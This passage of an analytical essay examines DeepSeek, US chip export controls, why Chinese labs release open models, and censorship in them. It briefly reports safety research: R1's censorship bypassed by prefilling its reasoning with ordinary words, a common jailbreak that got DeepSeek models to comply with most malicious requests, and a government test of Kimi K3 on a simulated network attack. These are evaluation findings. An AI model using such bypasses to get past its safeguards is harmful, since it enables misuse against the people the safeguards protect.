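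In July 2026, minutes of a long meeting between Liang and investors leaked. According to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips or their equivalent, most of it delivered in the previous two months. That would mean DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before the spring, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's figure of 50,000. Liang blamed compute for every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent, and said DeepSeek had got comparable results with about a twentieth of the leading American labs' computing power.

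DeepSeek did not confirm the minutes, and Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. Liang reportedly paused the next funding round in anger at the leak, so at least part of the transcript was probably genuine. He was also raising money, which gave him a reason to describe a gap that more funding could close. Still, his account agrees with Xu's that the controls held DeepSeek back but did not stop it.

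Figures for China as a whole suggest the same. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that high-bandwidth memory, the addition Xu had singled out in December 2024, limits its output. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed much higher Huawei output than any public estimate for 2025 and still calculated only 5% of Nvidia's total for that year, falling to 2% in 2027.

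These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, so they don't measure what Chinese labs can use. The labs also have older Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad and smuggled chips. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), which summarises the Chinese press, lists a June report that big technology firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's banned B300s directly instead of through intermediaries. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said in the leaked minutes that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If he said it, that supports Lutnick's complaint about evasion, at least for 2026.

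Since the H200 decision, part of the compute shortage has been Beijing's choice. The chips waiting in Hong Kong amount to roughly 30 times DeepSeek's stock by Liang's count. US export controls can explain why Chinese labs were short of compute in 2024 and 2025, but they explain less of the shortage now.

### Whether the controls backfired

Some critics think the controls made Chinese AI stronger. After R1, many people argued that a shortage of chips had forced DeepSeek's engineers to be clever. This argument has some support. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) found that the model's design shifts work from calculation to memory and uses many weaker chips in parallel to make up for their limits.

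Xu traced DeepSeek's skill to High-Flyer's own data centre, which he thought dated from about 2019, years before the controls. Efficiency also doesn't replace chips, because a lab with DeepSeek's methods and ten times its hardware would do better still. DeepSeek publishes those methods, so American labs can use them too.

A more serious objection is that the controls may have helped China's chip industry. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute before the controls. Ray Wang, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune that Nvidia's forced absence left "a big market void" for Chinese competitors. *The End of Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that countries under such controls build their own industries or find other technologies, and that American companies often lose the market for good. In *H200*, Lewis makes a similar case from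 the history of controls since the 1980s and concludes that America should try to capture the Chinese market.

Xu's complaint that Washington neglects its own industry overlaps with this one. His example was Intel, whose chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, left just as the December 2024 rules came out. Lost sales in China leave American firms with less to spend on research, which would make the neglect worse. But Xu called Washington's focus on controls an overemphasis and didn't ask for them to be removed, and a government can restrict exports while subsidising factories.

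Beijing's refusal of the H20 and H200 is the best evidence for the backfire argument, since it shows a government willing to give up good chips now to help its own manufacturers later. It also shows that selling more chips may not win the market back, which weakens Lewis's remedy. Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022, but the controls changed the incentives of private companies, which had been happy with Nvidia. So far the benefit to Chinese chipmakers has been far smaller than the harm from the shortage. That could change over a decade, so any verdict on the controls in 2026 is provisional.

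### Huawei and CUDA

Xu gave ChinaTalk a more specific warning about Huawei. Nearly all AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software layer, so a rival chip can attract few users even if it is faster on paper. DeepSeek's engineers had written code at a level below CUDA, close to the chip's own instructions, to get more performance from their hardware. That code is tied to Nvidia's chips, but the skill of writing it can be applied to others. Xu thought that if DeepSeek shared what it knew, Huawei could improve the software for its Ascend chips and reduce an American advantage that few people appreciated. Schneider thought Huawei's real limit was manufacturing, because it couldn't import the machines it needed.

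Xu returned to chips twice that summer. *H20 and the Broken Export Control Debate* (Xu, 2025), a July post for paying subscribers, is subtitled "Guess what, Chinese tech companies hate Huawei too!" The subtitle suggests that many of Huawei's customers would rather not depend on it, but doesn't address whether the H20 should be on sale.

Xu's view shifted more clearly in his August post. DeepSeek had said that UE8M0 FP8, a number format in its V3.1 model, was meant for Chinese chips that would soon appear. The format gives up more precision than V3 did to save memory, which suits weaker processors. Chinese chip shares soared. On Interconnected, Xu called January's panic a "headfake" and this the real DeepSeek moment, because Chinese chipmakers could now design for DeepSeek's models instead of trying to catch up with Nvidia. He still wrote that export controls had "hobbled" Chinese chip manufacturing,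 and he had expected SMIC to need years to meet domestic demand. Now he thought SMIC's existing processes "may just be enough", although DeepSeek's bet could also "fail spectacularly". He was less sure that the controls' effect would last, though he had not concluded that they were failing.

DeepSeek did later help Huawei. In September 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) relayed a report that DeepSeek was training some models on Huawei chips but still using Nvidia's for its largest. DeepSeek optimised V4, previewed in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Zhang, the leaked minutes describe DeepSeek's own programming language, which reduces its reliance on CUDA and lowers performance by only 1 to 2%. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of the new Ascend 950 chips, and that Liang said he was buying them mainly to support a domestic hardware industry.

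Chinese chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's GB300s does the work of about three to five Ascend chips when running a model, but eight to ten when training one. By his figures, 50,000 of the latest Ascends could train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five. He found no proof that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for V4's initial training, the most demanding stage. Meituan did train LongCat on Chinese chips, but it performs well below the leading models.

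Xu was right that DeepSeek's engineers would weaken CUDA's hold in China, but he was wrong to call software the bigger struggle. In the minutes, Liang named production capacity as Huawei's main constraint and expected the remaining software problems to be largely solved within a year. Epoch's finding about memory supports Liang, and both support Schneider.

### Looser rules and DeepSeek's need for money

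DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June 2026, is weak evidence for Xu's prediction that looser controls would send the company to outside investors. Washington had eased the H200 rules that January, but hardly any H200s had reached China by the time the round closed. DeepSeek had also reportedly begun to look for venture capital soon after R1, well before Washington loosened any controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

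Other explanations for DeepSeek's fundraising are more convincing. The Information reported that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising money. In *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*, crossingriver gave keeping staff as the first reason. Rivals had hired away at least five core researchers since mid-2025, and DeepSeek needed a market valuation to price the share options it offered the rest. The second reason was the cost of computing. Liang told investors that even if he spent all the new money on compute, he couldn't train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Xu had correctly linked outside money to chips, but DeepSeek needed the money even while the best chips were hard to get.

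## Why Chinese labs release their models, and the risks of doing so

Chinese labs give their models away even though they are short of money and chips. Xu's first explanation, on ChinaTalk in January 2025, had little to do with business. He said many Chinese engineers now around forty, including Liang, grew up on Western open-source software. The Linux Foundation, which looks after the Linux operating system, began holding events in China in the mid-2000s, about when Liang started university. Six or seven years before the interview, these engineers began to want the world to use software they had written.

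Xu calls the developers' attitude *kaiyuan qinghuai*, roughly "open-source devotion". If a Silicon Valley company adopted their database, they would answer its questions and fix bugs in the middle of the night for free. He said they cared more about recognition than money because they knew that people in the West tended to dismiss Chinese technology as stolen or copied.

Xu saw this attitude first-hand at PingCAP and GitHub, so he is a good source on it in general, but he was guessing that Liang shared it. Liang's own words, which ChinaTalk set beside Xu's account, give the guess some support. Liang said that most people, when young, can devote themselves to something "without any materialistic aims".

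Schneider also saw national pride in the decision to release models. In his long 2023 interview, Liang presented DeepSeek as a gift to humanity, but by July 2024 he was talking about proving that Chinese engineers could do "hardcore innovation". Xu agreed that the two motives were in tension, but he didn't think they were irreconcilable. He said people at open-source conferences sort themselves by programming language, not nationality. He later told AI Proem that even calling an open model Chinese was "a bit of an anathema" to engineers. That is hard to reconcile with his first account, since engineers who want the West to respect Chinese technology need people to know where it came from.

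### The state's part

The Chinese government came to open source late. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, published in 2015, didn't mention open source. In 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology used the term 27 times in a planning document and set a target of two or three open-source communities with "global influence" by 2025. Xu joked on ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had let everyone in the ministry claim a success, whether or not they had contributed to it. He also noted that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had told the United Nations that China wanted to use open-source AI to help poorer countries. Xu thought Beijing saw openness as soft power, though he told Frazier and colleagues that he was speculating.

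In March 2026 Xu gave a longer account in Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source*, concluding that "the bureaucrats followed the code and the community". OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, gives the state a bigger role, arguing that Beijing chose open source as a development model to spread the cost of catching up with America and to get rid of foreign code that Chinese users couldn't control.

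Xu is more convincing about the origins. Between 2008 and 2013, Alibaba replaced its IBM and Oracle systems, partly with open-source software, because the old systems cost too much and couldn't grow fast enough. But OSW's description fits the years after 2019, when Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist. By Xu's own account, Huawei then published its operating systems and database software to survive, and led the creation of a foundation with government backing.

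### The commercial explanation

By March 2026, Xu was placing more emphasis on business reasons. He wrote that Chinese technology companies face slow growth at home and suspicion abroad, and that a free model lets foreign customers judge the technology without paying or signing anything. The company gives up some revenue at first but gains a reputation, so he called openness a "necessary, not a nice to have" part of expanding overseas. ChinaTalk's notes for his interview that month describe releasing open models as one of the few real ways for Chinese AI companies to win users abroad.

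The labs then try to earn money from hosting. When OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, became popular early in 2026, Moonshot and MiniMax were among the first companies to sell a version that customers didn't have to set up themselves.

Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases attract investors and staff, and that labs with few chips struggle to serve users while also training the next model. This largely explains why labs release their models, because a lab that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses less by letting other companies run it on their own hardware.

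Xu's two explanations are compatible if devotion motivates the engineers and commerce motivates the people who pay them. He doesn't quite say this, but in 2025 he tied DeepSeek's openness to its freedom from investors, and in 2026 he called DeepSeek an anomaly and said the other labs had increasingly sharp commercial instincts. The motive matters because a company that opens its models to win customers may stop when it has enough of them. Moonshot released K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. DeepSeek had released R1 under the standard MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, and Xu had praised it for that. DeepSeek has not abandoned openness since it took outside money, and in October 2026 it registered with the Chinese authorities to keep releasing models openly.

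### Censorship

Shortly before the ChinaTalk interview, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if everyone was going to use one open model, it should be American. He said DeepSeek's model would not criticise Xi Jinping and would deny that the Tiananmen Square killings had happened. Xu called this Zuckerberg's "Xi or me" argument, which Meta had used for years to fend off American regulators.

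Xu also tested models that he had downloaded to his laptop with a program called Ollama, and found that they behaved very differently from the chatbot on DeepSeek's website. He concluded that the censorship happens "more in the cloud layer than the models themselves", though some of it was in the models. His other example was Perplexity, an American search company that was running R1 on its own servers and promising no censorship.

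DeepSeek's service has its own filter. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 politically sensitive prompts to R1 through DeepSeek's API. For some of them, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

But R1's weights contain far more censorship than Xu thought. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the downloadable version with 30 questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. In 86 of those subjects, R1 censored more than 90% of its answers. It rarely refused outright, and usually skipped its written reasoning and gave a stock paragraph praising Chinese policy.

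The model Xu ran on his laptop probably gave him the wrong impression of R1. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, the same number as V3, and is far too big for an ordinary laptop. He didn't name the version he ran, but it was most likely one of the six small models that DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues gave these small models about 10,000 questions that R1 had censored, and none of them censored more than 0.3%. V3 censored about 13% of the same questions. Because the researchers chose only questions that R1 had censored, these figures exaggerate the contrast between R1 and the small models, but the small models are clearly a poor guide to how R1 itself behaves.

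Perplexity is also a poor example. It went on to retrain R1 with 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics, which would have been pointless if moving the model to American servers had been enough to remove the censorship. The retrained model censored none of Naseh's questions. The researchers also got round the censorship without retraining, by starting R1's reasoning with a few ordinary words. R1 then gave full answers to almost 98% of the questions it had previously censored. GPT-4.1, which they used as a judge, rated these answers more accurate than Perplexity's in 58% of cases.

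The US government's main evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The evaluators ran the weights themselves, so DeepSeek's website filter can't explain the result. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1, the newest model tested, repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese. Howard Lutnick used the NIST report to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the 5% rate in English is much less alarming than "four times as many" suggests.

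Language made an even bigger difference with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST found that it agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

Xu was therefore wrong about where most of R1's censorship sits, but right that users aren't stuck with it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a similar result from the American firm CTGT, which trained a new model on a DeepSeek model's output. The new model's answer to a question about the Uyghurs was that evidence showed the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities". By June 2026 Xu had a better version of his argument, one that doesn't depend on where the model runs. He and Lambert wrote that engineers can "tune out" censorship from an open model.

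He also argued that the issue hardly matters to most businesses, which want AI to summarise customer calls or search internal documents. Schneider agreed that almost nobody asks a chatbot about Tiananmen. That is a fair answer for an insurance company, but not for a school or a news service, whose staff may not know there is anything in the model to remove.

### Misuse

Anyone who can retrain a released model to remove its censorship of Tiananmen can also retrain it to help with an attack, and the developer can't switch off copies already downloaded. Schneider raised this danger on ChinaTalk. He said the models of January 2025 could write poetry or perhaps book a restaurant, but couldn't hack a city's hospitals. He expected that to change, and his "base case" was that Beijing would then restrict what its companies could release.

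Schneider also feared that one disturbed person might use AI to make a biological weapon. Xu said this sort of case "concerns me much more" than what governments might do with AI. He conceded that open release makes such misuse harder to prevent, since developers usually don't know who is using their work. He called this "both the beauty and curse" of open source and hoped harmless uses would win.

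DeepSeek's early models gave him little reason for confidence. In its 2025 evaluation, NIST tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's safeguards. The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Openness may not be the main reason, because the American models included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published. But safeguards that fail against a common jailbreak would offer even less protection against someone who can retrain the model.

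Hacking is the risk that governments have measured best. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the gap had shrunk that year. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders. The testers gave K3 access to the network, and it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. On a harder set of 41 tasks, the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 and K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

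K3 therefore added little to what a capable attacker could already do in July. This is reassuring only for now, because Chinese models have been just months behind American ones. Open models also help defenders. The Decoder mentions that when OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company used open-weight models to fight them off.

### Testing models before release

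In December 2024, Frazier asked Xu what he would do as America's "AI czar". Xu said he would regulate lightly. He said Chinese companies had to register or seek approval for even a routine chatbot update, and he thought ChatGPT could never have come out under such rules. For the gravest dangers, though, he wanted government experts to test every new model before its release, as Anthropic already let nuclear specialists do, to make sure that it didn't help people build weapons. He said every country should do the same to remove the risk "once and for all".

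No test can do that, but testing is still a sensible safeguard for a closed model, because the company can fix problems that come up later. With an open model, the testers have only one chance to find problems, and they also have to guess what people might retrain it to do. Testing also protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. The British and American institutes tested K3 before its weights came out, much as Xu had recommended, but they had no authority over a company in Beijing.

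Xu's plan therefore needs a Chinese tester, but he told Frazier that China had no AI safety institute as far as he knew. Several agencies were fighting over who would run one. He took this as a sign that China's leaders gave AI safety a lower priority than Americans did, though he added that it didn't mean they were indifferent.

Xu's remark was soon out of date. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, not a government agency like Britain's AISI, so Xu's point that China had no single official body remains more accurate. His inference about priorities is weaker. The US government dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name in 2025, renaming it CAISI, while Xi Jinping ended a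 speech on AI in July 2026 with a call to guard better against "loss of control". Webster notes that in Chinese official language this phrase covers more than runaway AI, but thinks it certainly includes that.

### The case for and against a ban

In June 2026 Xu and Lambert argued against banning open models in the United States. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and they feared that open source would be next. They wrote that open source lets students learn without paying large companies, lets people try out ideas cheaply, and helps small companies challenge big ones, as Linux did with Windows. They saw open models as the only counterweight to a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. They argued that a ban would hurt American start-ups that depend on cheap Chinese models and push other countries towards China. They wanted the government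 to support American open models instead.

Their economic argument is strong, but their security argument is not. It relies on an old programmers' saying, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." That is true of source code, which people can read, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading through the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Xu himself had insisted in 2024 that open weights were not open source, because the companies kept the more important parts to themselves. The op-ed devotes one sentence to the security of open models that may reach the frontier, calling it "worth monitoring". It doesn't mention the rogue actors Xu had worried about on ChinaTalk or the government testing he had proposed to Frazier.

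People who favour restrictions can build their case on those two omissions. Once an open model's weights are out, its developer cannot watch for misuse, ban an account or repair a weak safeguard, as a closed lab can. If a future model could help a small group cause a pandemic, a single release would be enough to create that danger, and no later law could undo it. Most of the benefits that Xu and Lambert list come from models well below that level, so a government could keep nearly all of those benefits while restricting only the most dangerous models.

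This is a good argument for testing and for limiting the release of the most capable models, but a poor one for an American ban on Chinese models. A ban would stop law-abiding companies from using weights that criminals could still download elsewhere. Keeping a dangerous Chinese model off the internet would require Beijing to stop its release.

The debate in Washington after K3 came out in July was only partly about this kind of danger. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a worry that China might gain an advantage in hacking, but also a commercial worry. Chan estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the price, which threatens companies that are counting on high fees to pay for their data centres. American labs wanted the government to act against distillation. Chan thought it should help, but warned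 that large-scale copying is hard to tell from ordinary use, and that copying alone couldn't explain how close K3 had come to American models. Xu had already suggested that the contest was not only between countries in the subtitle of his February 2025 post *DeepSeek Diffusion*: "It's about open vs closed, not (just) about the US vs China".

### Beijing's own limits

Beijing was considering restrictions on Chinese models while Americans were arguing about keeping them out. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on three unnamed people, that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), concern about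 American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting Chinese technology. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, cites policy analysts who warned that the rules might soon change.

Ten days later Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster disagreed with people who thought this settled the matter, because Xi had listed security and control next. Webster doubted that Beijing would fear dissidents using open models, since it already watches the Chinese internet so closely. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests were a more likely reason for a crackdown.

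On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's list of controlled exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that companies would have to register before exporting any of them. Companies could not export models trained on what the state classes as "core data", and exports of models trained on "important data" would be restricted. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

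Schneider's forecast has therefore begun to come true, though the draft is at least as much about protecting Chinese data and technology as about preventing the disasters he had in mind. The draft also creates a problem for Xu's one piece of advice to Beijing, which was to let AI companies train on more of the government's high-quality data. A lab that did so might no longer be free to publish the resulting model.

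The draft would also change the commercial calculation. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft exempts foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even when the models are on the list. A Chinese lab could therefore sell a closed service abroad without registering, but would need to register before giving its weights away.
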